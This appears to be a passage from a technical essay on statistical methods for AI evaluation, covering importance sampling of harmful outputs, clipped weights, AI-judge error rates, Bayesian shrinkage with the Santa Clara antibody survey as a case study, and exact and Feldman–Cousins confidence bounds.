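Estimates can also be impossibly high. This happens with importance sampling, which estimates how often one system does something by studying another system that does it more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

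Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, then sample answers from the altered version. An AI judge marks each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Each answer also gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the altered model would. An answer that the altered model gives fifty times as often as the original does gets a weight of 1/50. Multiplying each mark by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would mark the original model's answers as harmful. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

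The method fails if the altered model rarely does something that the original does more often. Suppose the original model helps with a dangerous request in 3% of its answers, openly in 1% and hidden in a story in 2%. The altered model helps openly in 50% of its answers but hides the help in a story in only 0.01%. Open help then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and a story has a weight of 0.02/0.0001, or 200.

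An evaluator who samples 100 answers from the altered model will see no stories 99% of the time. About 50 answers will help openly, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.02/100, or 0.01, which is a third of the true rate. In the other 1% of evaluations, one story adds 200/100 to the estimate and brings it to about 2.01, which would mean that the model helps 201% of the time. The average over all evaluations is exactly the true rate, 0.03.

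Limiting the final estimate to 1 helps, but limiting the weights helps much more. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold, and recommends the square root of the number of samples as a general choice of threshold, which is 10 here. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) instead sets weights above the threshold to zero.

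| Method | Estimate with no story | Estimate with one story | Average estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.030 | 0.0400 |
| Final estimate clipped to 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.0098 |
| Weights above 10 cut to 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| Weights above 10 set to zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

The methods with the smallest mean squared error are also the most biased, and they understate the harm by a factor of about three.

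### What limits the bias from clipped weights

Cutting the weights causes bias only for answers whose weights exceed the threshold. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the size of the bias can't exceed the original model's probability of giving one of those answers. In the example, only the stories exceed the threshold. They have a probability of 0.02, and the bias is −0.019. Ionides also shows that the variance is at most the threshold times the average squared value of the quantity, divided by the number of samples, which is 10 × 0.03/100 = 0.003 in the example. If the threshold grows with the number of samples, but more slowly, both the bias and the variance shrink to zero.

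The choice of threshold matters a lot. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) points out that a threshold of zero always gives an estimate of zero, which has no variance. Ionides tested several rules on a problem with a known answer, in which the sampling distribution was too narrow. The square-root rule came close to the best possible threshold. A threshold that grew only with the fourth root of the sample size did badly in large samples because bias came to dominate the error.

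Evaluators can also estimate how much bias clipping may have introduced. The raw weights average 1 in the long run, so if the evaluator sets the largest ones to zero, the shortfall from 1 is the probability of everything left out. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses this shortfall to put a bound on the bias. In the example, the remaining weights average 0.98 in the long run, so the missing answers can add at most 0.02, and the harm rate must lie between 0.01 and 0.03. Measuring such a small shortfall takes far more than 100 samples, though, because the average of 100 weights has a standard error of about 0.10. The paper used data from 22 million pages of Bing search results, with random variation in the threshold that decides which adverts appear prominently, to predict the effects of lowering that threshold by about 18%. The predictions closely matched what happened on pages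 where Bing had lowered it.

A better sampling plan can make clipping unnecessary. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive sampling, which draws some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the answers come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate stays unbiased. In the example, the mean squared error falls to 0.0019. Sampling only from the original model would have reduced it further, to 0.0003, because the altered model produced the stories less often.

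Stable weights don't guarantee a good estimate either. Landesberg and Narayan evaluated several language-model configurations by reweighting answers that another configuration had already given. Before they stabilized the weights, a few answers had so much of the total weight that the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative) was under 1% of the actual number. Stabilizing raised it to over 80%. But the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about what chance would give, because the old answers rarely resembled those the other configurations would give. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

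### Keeping the judge's error rates within bounds

Evaluators who use an AI judge can also constrain its error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate from a small set of outputs marked by both people and a judge, and a much larger set marked only by the judge. Here, the judge's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its false-positive rate (one minus specificity) is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

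The method searches for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make all the marks most likely. It considers only judge error rates inside 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-marked outputs. If the judge flagged 9 of 10 known failures, for instance, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.71 and 0.94. This rules out estimates that depend on an implausibly good or bad judge when humans have marked few outputs.

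Shen and colleagues tested the method on a small model's mistakes in classifying toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of standard methods without such constraints. They then divided the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates separately in each group. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers when human labels were scarce. These gains are smaller than the 55% reduction from clipping in the sixteen-option example, where the raw estimator was much worse.

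Wrong constraints cause a bias that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simple case where the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at particular values. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable outputs, and there are ten outputs marked only by the judge for every one marked by a human. If the evaluator fixes the false-positive rate at 12% instead of 10%, their formulas give a bias of about −1.8 percentage points. The constrained estimate then has a smaller mean squared error than the unconstrained one only up to about 120 human labels.

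When failures are rare, mistakes about the false-positive rate matter most. At a failure rate of 2%, such a mistake causes 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake about sensitivity. Intervals reduce this risk because they narrow around the observed rates as human labels accumulate. But Shen and colleagues use the same human labels to set the intervals and to fit the model, which their theory doesn't cover.

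### Listing the gradings that are logically possible

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out every grading consistent with the answers instead of making a single estimate. His first example is a test of 10 items, each in class a or class b. Before anyone sees the answers, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of a items, the number of those labelled correctly, and the number of b items labelled correctly. If the test-taker answers "a" four times and "b" six times, only 35 remain, since zero to four of the "a" answers and zero to six of the "b" answers could be right.

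Those 35 still include every score from zero to perfect. A second test-taker narrows the possibilities, because both are graded against the same answer key. If the second one answers "a" seven times and "b" three times, the two must disagree on at least three items, so they can't both have perfect scores.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm for AI judges. On 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, one set of human graders preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. He reports that requiring both graders to be more than 46% correct in each category would set off the alarm. But his counts allow higher accuracies than that. If the first answer was actually better 6 times, the second was better 15 times, and 4 pairs were tied, both graders could be at least two-thirds correct in every category. The counts guarantee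 an alarm only if the evaluator requires more than two-thirds correct in each category.

Even so, the alarm needs no answer key and no assumptions about how often the judges err. Its main weakness is that agreement between the judges rules nothing out, since two judges that make the same mistakes will never trigger it.

### How to read a clipped zero

Many clipped estimates fall exactly at the limit of the possible range. In the sixteen-option example, 48% of evaluations would give an accuracy of exactly zero for a system that answers one question in five correctly, and a reader could easily conclude that the system has no ability.

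That mistake is more dangerous with harm rates. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. The corrected harm rate is zero or negative whenever the judge flags 5% of outputs or fewer. With 200 outputs, this happens about 21% of the time, and the harm rate after clipping is then 0%.

Even a zero that didn't come from clipping can be weak evidence. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when they sampled one answer per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 per request.

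The bias from clipping can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the quantity being estimated. Clipping at zero raises the average estimate. This makes a weak medical system look more accurate at diagnosis than it is, but it also overstates harm rates and knowledge of how to make weapons, which is the more cautious error. Clipping importance weights lowers the average estimate of any quantity that can't be negative, so it makes harmful behaviour look rarer than it is.

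Defenders of clipping can meet most of these objections by also publishing the raw value. An evaluator might report "accuracy 0% (raw estimate −50%, from 3 excluded picks in 30 labels)". Readers then have the better single guess for this system and can see how unreliable the zero is. For importance sampling, publishing the raw estimate isn't enough. In the story example, 99% of evaluations have no large weights to clip, so the raw and clipped estimates are both 0.01, a third of the true rate.

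## The case for priors and shrinkage

Clipping gives an accuracy estimate of zero whether there are two, three or six excluded picks. Bayesian estimation gives a different estimate for each count while keeping every estimate within the range of possible accuracies. The evaluator starts with a prior and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which shows how likely each accuracy is given the data. An evaluator who needs a single number usually reports the average of the posterior, called the posterior mean.

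### Three excluded picks and three priors

In the sixteen-option example, a system with accuracy A picks the excluded option with probability (1−A)/15, so the likelihood of exactly three such picks in 30 labels is proportional to (1−A)³ × (14+A)²⁷. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood within that range. The posterior has a mean of about 0.26, but it is wide, with a 5% chance that the accuracy is above 0.62.

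| Excluded options picked, out of 30 | Unbiased | Clipped | Posterior mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The prior also pulls down perfect scores, which clipping leaves unchanged. If the true accuracy is 0.20, the posterior mean has a mean squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for clipping and 0.38 for the unbiased estimate. But always estimating 0.5 does almost as well, so much of the improvement comes from staying near the middle. The posterior mean also has a bias of 0.22, more than that of the clipped estimate. For a system with a true accuracy of 0.9, it has a higher mean squared error than the unbiased estimate (0.08 against 0.05), because with 30 labels it can never exceed 0.66.

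Other priors give very different answers. An evaluator who expects a low score, like those of earlier models on the sixteen-industry task, could reasonably start with a uniform prior and update it as if the model had given one right answer and seven wrong ones on ordinary labels. The resulting prior has a mean of 0.20, and three excluded picks lower this to 0.17. A developer who expects a much stronger model might instead assume seven right answers and one wrong one. That prior has a mean of 0.80, and the same three picks lower it only to 0.65. Both results are possible accuracies, but they mostly reflect what each person believed at the start.

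### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute early in the coronavirus pandemic depended on the same arithmetic. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford recruited 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, through Facebook and tested them for antibodies. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. After re-weighting the sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, the researchers estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of the county had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from areas with outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%. The researchers publicized their findings in op-eds and on national television.

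Critics pointed to the test's specificity. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 blood samples that couldn't have contained the antibodies, which suggests a specificity of about 99.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positive results would be false. But if the specificity were 98.5%, all 50 could be false, and a test with that specificity would still make two or fewer errors in 401 samples about 6% of the time. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, noted that the Stanford team's confidence interval for the specificity went down to 98.1%. At that specificity, the test would produce an average of 63 false positives even if nobody in the county had been infected.

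Bennett and Steyvers estimated the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity together, giving each a prior that slightly favors values near 50%. They put the infection rate between 0.27% and 1.72%. When they applied the Stanford team's re-weighting, which multiplied the rate by 1.87, the range became 0.49% to 3.21%. Their headline range, 0.27% to 3.21%, combines the lower end of the first range with the upper end of the second.

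Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, began with a similar model but used uniform priors. Their 95% interval, without re-weighting, ran from 0 to 1.8%. They then turned to the Stanford team's revised report, which drew on 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. The report assumed that the test performed equally well in every study, but the results varied too much for that. Gelman and Carpenter instead used a hierarchical model, which treats each study's specificity as a draw from a shared distribution, does the same for sensitivity, and estimates the average and spread of both distributions from the studies.

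With a weak prior on the spread, the interval for the infection rate widened to between 0 and 16%. An infection rate of 16% is possible when only 1.5% of people test positive if the test misses nine infections in ten. Three studies weren't enough to rule out a miss rate that high, even though the test caught at least 71% of infections in each. Gelman and Carpenter didn't believe the test varied so much between sites. They chose a stronger prior, under which the sensitivity at a new site would probably lie between 78% and 87%, and the interval for the infection rate narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

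| Analysis | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|
| Stanford team, re-weighted | 2.49% to 4.16% |
| Bennett and Steyvers | 0.27% to 1.72% |
| Bennett and Steyvers, re-weighted | 0.49% to 3.21% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, one specificity and sensitivity everywhere | 0 to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, hierarchical, weak prior | 0 to 16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, hierarchical, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

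The first range isn't directly comparable with the unweighted ones, because re-weighting alone nearly doubles the estimate. But the re-weighted reanalysis gives a range that extends much lower than the Stanford range, so the survey was weak evidence that infections were 50 times the confirmed cases. In *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) grant that the problem didn't require Bayesian methods and that other methods would give similar results with the same information. They argue that the Bayesian version was simpler and more transparent than the approximations in the original report.

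An evaluator is in the same position when an AI judge flags 1.5% of a system's outputs as harmful. If the evaluator has checked the judge on only 400 harmless outputs, the true harm rate could be close to zero.

### Learning the prior from many estimates

When an evaluator estimates many similar quantities, they can derive the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008), which tests such methods on baseball players, traces the idea to work by Herbert Robbins in the 1950s.

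The evaluator can't use the scatter of the estimates as the prior, because noise makes the scatter too wide. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that tasks with identical true success rates can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. If a system has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and tries each task five times, it will pass about three tasks on all five tries and fail about three on all five. An evaluator might conclude that the first three are easy and the other three impossible. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling every estimate toward a common value.

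Charles Stein proved in 1956 that shrinkage can reduce the total error whatever the true values are. His result covers three or more quantities whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same known variance. Willard James and Stein published a formula in 1961. For k observed values with variance s², and a target chosen in advance, it is

new estimate = target + [1 − (k−2)s²/D] × (observed value − target),

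where D is the sum of the squared distances between the observed values and the target. If the observed values lie about as close to the target as noise alone would put them, D is small and the formula pulls them in strongly. If they lie far away, it barely moves them. (When the bracket is negative, statisticians normally replace it with zero.) A bad target reduces the benefit, but the expected total squared error is still lower than without shrinkage.

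Suppose an evaluator estimates how often a system breaks a safety rule in each of ten groups of users, using 225 outputs per group, and sets the target at 10%. At that rate the standard error is 2 percentage points, which we use for every group for simplicity. Nine groups have a true rate of 10%, and the tenth has a true rate of 16%. In a typical sample, the first nine groups contribute about 36 to D, and the tenth contributes another 36. The bracket is then 1 − (8 × 4)/72, or 0.56. An observed rate of 12% becomes 11.1%, and an observed rate of 16% becomes 13.3%.

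| Mean squared error, in squared percentage points | Without shrinkage | With James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine ordinary groups | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| The unusual group | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| Total for all ten | 40.0 | 23.9 |

The total error falls by 40%, but the error for the unusual group almost triples. Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. This result is good for an evaluator who cares about average accuracy across the groups, but bad for one who is looking for the dangerous group.

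### Why the best score is usually too high

Shrinkage also corrects the error that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Suppose 20 models each answer 100 questions and all have a true accuracy of 70%. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the 20 will be about 78% on average, because the top scorer is the luckiest model.

If the models differ in true accuracy, the winner is probably better than average, but its score still overstates its accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a sampling variance of about 21 squared points. The observed scores then have a variance of 9 + 21, or 30, and the highest of 20 will be about 80% on average. Only 9/30 of the variance comes from real differences, so the best estimate keeps three tenths of the winner's lead over the average, which gives 70 + 0.3 × 10, or 73%. If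 the true accuracies follow a normal distribution, this is also the winner's true accuracy on average. The shrunken estimate needs no further adjustment for having selected the highest score, provided the prior is right.

*In-season prediction of batting averages* gives a formula that works without an explicit prior. Take the slope of the log density of observed scores at the score being corrected, multiply it by that score's sampling variance, and add the result to the score. Near the top of the range, scores become rarer as they increase, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. In the example, the slope at 80% is −10/30, so the corrected score is again 80 − 21 × 10/30 = 73. The slope is hard to estimate near the top of the range because evaluators have the fewest scores there.

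If every model answers the same number of questions, shrinkage reduces the winner's lead but doesn't change who wins. Shrinkage can change the winner when some models answer more questions than others. A model that scores 77% on 1,000 questions has a sampling variance of only about 2, so its estimate shrinks only to about 76%, which is higher than the shrunken estimate for the model that scored 80% on 100 questions.

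Luck in a model's score can come from its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, as well as from the sample of questions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences, the same ratio as the 9/30 above. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models, because a different scaffold can change which model looks best. On the least reliable benchmark, someone predicting how a model would do with other scaffolds and tasks should keep only about 15% of its lead over the average.

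*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also reports posterior means instead of raw scores, and recommends declaring one model better than another only if their credible intervals don't overlap. In simulations and on four sets of competition math problems, its rankings were more stable than those based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### Hierarchical models of automated graders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published hierarchical Bayesian models for this kind of work. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models the grades that people and AI judges give to the same answers on a 1-to-10 scale. Each grade depends on a hidden quality score, the sum of terms for the grader's leniency, the model that wrote the answer and other factors, such as the question's difficulty. An evaluator can therefore compare two models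 and check the judge for bias in a single analysis. Additional terms show whether a judge favors long answers or answers from its own model family.

When there are several graders, the model treats each human grader's leniency as a draw from one distribution and each AI judge's leniency as a draw from another. If a grader has marked only a few answers, the model pulls its estimate of that grader's leniency toward the average for graders of the same type. Statisticians usually call this form of shrinkage partial pooling.

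In one demonstration, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which normally suggests that the grades are useless. Agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated leniency, because the graders had mostly differed in how generous they were. But all the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find the kinds of bias built into it but don't show that real judges have those biases.

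Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) applied similar models to real benchmark results in *HiBayES*. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. The shrunken scores were close to the raw ones, as expected with so much data. The overall score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more. The model got 47% on coding and 84% on reading, and its raw average is about 78% because most of the questions were about reading. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two areas. That change has little to do with priors, since an evaluator could also weight the two areas equally by averaging their scores.

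Partial pooling matters more for agents, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods using different amounts of data from an agent benchmark. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results. However, an estimate that depends mostly on its prior is also stable, so this stability doesn't prove that the hierarchical estimates are accurate.

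*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which two models were known to differ across three tasks. One task had few questions, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to 0.0097. Because the interval includes zero, an evaluator would have missed the difference. The paper suggests a hierarchical model whose prior reduces the noise from the small task.

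### Smoothing the scores of subgroups

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) report the most thorough test on real data in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They estimate how well a system does on each type of task when only a few answers of each type have been graded. Their method treats the true score on each type as a prediction plus a random deviation. It gives the type's own estimate a weight of σ²/(σ²+d), where σ² is the variance of the deviations and d is the sampling variance of that estimate, and gives the prediction the remaining weight.

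The experiment used 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. Microsoft's phi-4 model had answered all of them, so its true accuracy on each type was known. Each of 100 trials used a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, to estimate the 34 accuracies. The extra information available for every question was whether a small older model had answered it correctly and what share of earlier models had.

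| Method | Typical error using the older model's answers | Typical error using the share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Corrected with the extra information | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Corrected and smoothed | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Corrected and smoothed, with related types grouped | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The best method cut the root mean squared error by 28%, and its 95% intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time. Most of this gain came from the extra information. When Kawano and colleagues only shrank the raw scores toward a common average, the error barely fell. Shrinkage helps most when the evaluator has a good idea of what each subgroup's score should be.

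Evaluators don't usually know the true scores, so they need another way to decide how much to smooth. Kawano and colleagues divide the graded sample into five random parts, fit each method to four of them, and compare its estimates with the raw scores in the fifth. Because the raw scores are noisy, this comparison makes every method look worse than it is. The researchers estimate the noise and subtract it, allowing for the fact that the estimates and the raw scores come from the same overall sample.

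They tested this on 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 subgroups by chatbot and type of conversation. Again they used 10% of the ratings. The raw subgroup averages had a typical error of 2.5 points. In one worked example, the procedure selected a smoothing method with a typical error of 1.5 points. Over 100 samples, the error it reported for its chosen method averaged 1.07 times the true error. Without the correction, the reported error was four times too large.

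The procedure needs a random sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled at about twice the normal rate from responses that users had rejected, and did not adjust for it, the resulting bias remained no matter how many ratings they used.

The validation score is also an average over subgroups, weighted by traffic, so a method can get the best score even if it badly misjudges one small subgroup. In the chatbot data, the subgroups with the fewest ratings also had the lowest satisfaction. Pulling their estimates toward the overall average would have made the worst parts of the service look better, unless the extra information had predicted their low satisfaction.

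### When the prior decides the answer

Critics of Bayesian estimates object that the prior can determine the result when there is little data, as it does with 30 complementary labels. Bennett and Steyvers provide another example in an appendix. The lower end of their interval for the infection rate was 0.01% with uniform priors and 1.79% with priors concentrated around 50%. No epidemiologist would have expected half the county to be infected in April 2020, but nothing in the calculation shows that the prior is unreasonable.

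The usual reply is to run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different priors. Gelman and Carpenter found that changing the prior for how much the test varied hardly moved their middle estimate of the infection rate but moved the upper limit a lot. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, automate part of this check with software that slightly strengthens or weakens the prior, then the data, and measures how far the posterior moves each time. For the hierarchical model with weak priors, the infection rate had a sensitivity of 0.102 to the prior and 0.012 to the data, which the software flagged as "potential strong prior / weak likelihood".

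Defenders also argue that methods without a stated prior make similar assumptions less openly. The Stanford team treated the test as equally good everywhere, which in effect is a prior that allows no variation between sites. Luettgau and colleagues add that writing a prior down lets other researchers criticize it, and they recommend simulating data from the prior beforehand to see whether the results look sensible.

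These are good replies, but they don't make the estimate reliable. A sensitivity analysis can show that the prior matters, but not which prior is right. In the sixteen-option example, it would show that the accuracy could be 0.17, 0.26 or 0.65, depending on the prior, and only more labels could resolve this. Sometimes even more data of the same kind won't help. Hardy and colleagues warn that if two sets of agents share no models, scaffolds or benchmarks, a hierarchical model will still estimate the difference between them, but the estimate will have no empirical basis.

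Some evaluators prefer to avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for AI evaluation, commits to methods without priors, although it concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* likewise says that a Bayesian approach is only one of several options.

### A dangerous group among harmless ones

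The other serious objection is that shrinkage makes a dangerous outlier look more like its harmless peers. In the ten-group example, it lowered one group's estimated rate from 16% to 13.3%, which could bring that group under a limit for release. The formula in effect assumes that the groups are similar, which is wrong for exactly the groups that are dangerous.

Statisticians can respond with a heavier-tailed prior, under which most groups are similar but a few may be very different. Suppose the evaluator believes that the groups' true rates are spread around 10%. The evaluator could use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a Cauchy distribution whose middle half covers the same range but whose tails are much thicker.

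| Observed | Estimate with normal prior | Estimate with Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 45 violations in 225 outputs (20%) | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| 36 violations in 225 outputs (16%) | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 violations in 25 outputs (16%) | 10.6% | 11.1% |

The Cauchy prior leaves a clear outlier almost unchanged. It shrinks an observed rate of 16% proportionally more, because that rate is only three standard errors from the average. With 25 outputs, the standard error is 6 points, and both priors pull the estimate most of the way back to 10%. Heavier tails keep a dangerous group's estimate from being pulled toward the average only when there is enough data to show that the group is different, but evaluators are most tempted to use shrinkage on small groups. Heavier tails also preserve more flukes, and ten groups are far too few to show how heavy the tails should be.

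## The case for reporting a bound instead of a point estimate

After three excluded picks in 30 labels, the unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy is −0.5, the clipped estimate is 0 and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.26. Some statisticians would rather report an upper bound than choose among these estimates. Thirty weak labels are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 0 from one of 0.26, but they can rule out some higher values. These statisticians judge a method by whether its bounds are wrong no more often than the stated error rate, and care little about its bias.

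### Exact limits and the rule of three

The simplest case is one where people can grade outputs reliably. Suppose they check 300 outputs and find none harmful. If the true harm rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An evaluator who declares the harm rate below 1% whenever all 300 outputs are harmless will therefore be wrong at most about 5% of the time. For n harmless outputs, solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

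The Clopper–Pearson method extends this to samples with some harmful outputs. Its upper limit is the harm rate at which a count this low or lower would occur 5% of the time. With 2 harmful outputs in 200, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is 3.1%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI judges, includes a short proof that such limits hold at their stated error rate for any sample size. The limit can fall below the true rate only if the count is unusually low, and counts that low have a total probability of at most 5%.

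Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error rate is usually below 5%, so the limits are looser than they need to be. For this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

### Testing every possible accuracy

The same reasoning works for complementary labels. For each possible accuracy, the evaluator calculates how often a system with that accuracy would pick the excluded option at least three times in 30. If the result is less than 5%, the evaluator rejects that accuracy. The remaining accuracies form the interval. The test rejects the true accuracy at most 5% of the time, so the interval contains it at least 95% of the time.

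| Accuracy tested | Chance of three or more excluded picks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.7% |

The chance reaches 5% at an accuracy of 0.58, so 0.58 is the upper limit. The result is modest, but it required no prior and no decision about what to do with −0.5.

Many evaluators would instead report the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. For three excluded picks, this gives −2.1 to 1.1, which includes every possible accuracy. The interval is much worse with no excluded picks, because the standard error formula then gives zero and the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0, a perfect score with no uncertainty. If the true accuracy is 0.20, this happens in 19% of evaluations, and the supposed 95% interval misses the true accuracy in about 20%.

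The exact method doesn't support that conclusion when a system avoids all 30 excluded options, because a system that gets every question wrong would do so 13% of the time. Ruling out an accuracy of zero takes 44 labels with no excluded option picked. Showing that accuracy is above 50% takes 89, compared with five ordinary labels if the system answers all five questions correctly.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults when using ordinary labels. On a 20-question benchmark about using software tools, some standard-error intervals extended beyond the possible range and others had zero width. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

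### When the data rule out every possible value

Each additional excluded pick lowers the upper limit on accuracy. The limit is 0.30 after four such picks. After five, the test rejects every possible accuracy and the interval is empty, because even a system that gets everything wrong would make five or more such picks only 4.6% of the time.

Physicists have the same problem with quantities that can't be negative. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins (1998) discuss a measurement whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The usual 90% upper limit is the measured value plus 1.28, so a measurement of −1.8 gives a limit of −0.52, which is below every possible value. The physicist then knows that this is one of the 10% of cases where the method fails.

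Feldman and Cousins still test each possible value, but they change which results count as surprising. For each result, they divide its probability under the value being tested by its probability under the possible value that fits it best. They accept results in descending order of this ratio until the total probability reaches at least 95% (or another chosen level). Five excluded picks are unlikely at an accuracy of zero, but no possible accuracy makes them more likely, so the ratio is 1 and the interval includes zero. Every result has a best-fitting possible value, which is included for the same reason, so the interval is never empty.

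| Excluded picks in 30 | Unbiased estimate | Standard 95% upper limit | Feldman–Cousins 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 5 | −1.5 | none | 0.32 |
| 7 | −2.5 | none | 0.24 |

The method also corrects a habit that Feldman and Cousins call "flip-flopping", in which a physicist reports an upper limit when the result looks small and a two-sided interval when it looks large. In their example, using the data to choose the type of interval reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 85% for some true values. Their own intervals change from one form to the other automatically.

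Critics object that the limit keeps falling as the estimate becomes less believable. Seven excluded picks suggest a problem with the labels, yet they produce the tightest limit in the table. *Confidence intervals with a priori parameter bounds* (2014) calls it paradoxical that the least reliable results give the strongest constraints.

In 1998, a neutrino experiment called KARMEN expected 2.88 background events (false alarms from other causes) and saw no events at all. Roe and Woodroofe report in *Setting Confidence Belts* that the Feldman–Cousins method gave a 90% upper limit of 1.08 on the average number of real events. An experiment that expected no background and also saw nothing would have had a limit of about 2.3, the 90% counterpart of the rule of three. They think the limit should be about 2.3 in both cases, because seeing no events means there were no false alarms, however many the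 physicists expected. An evaluator would be in the same position if an AI judge that normally raises three false alarms flagged nothing.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) argues that the remedy can be worse than the problem, because a narrow interval looks like a precise result, while nobody would mistake an empty one for a real limit. *Optimal confidence intervals for bounded parameters* (2009) proposes a different construction whose intervals don't vanish for very negative measurements. It argues that such measurements should make physicists question their model of the experiment rather than welcome a tight bound.

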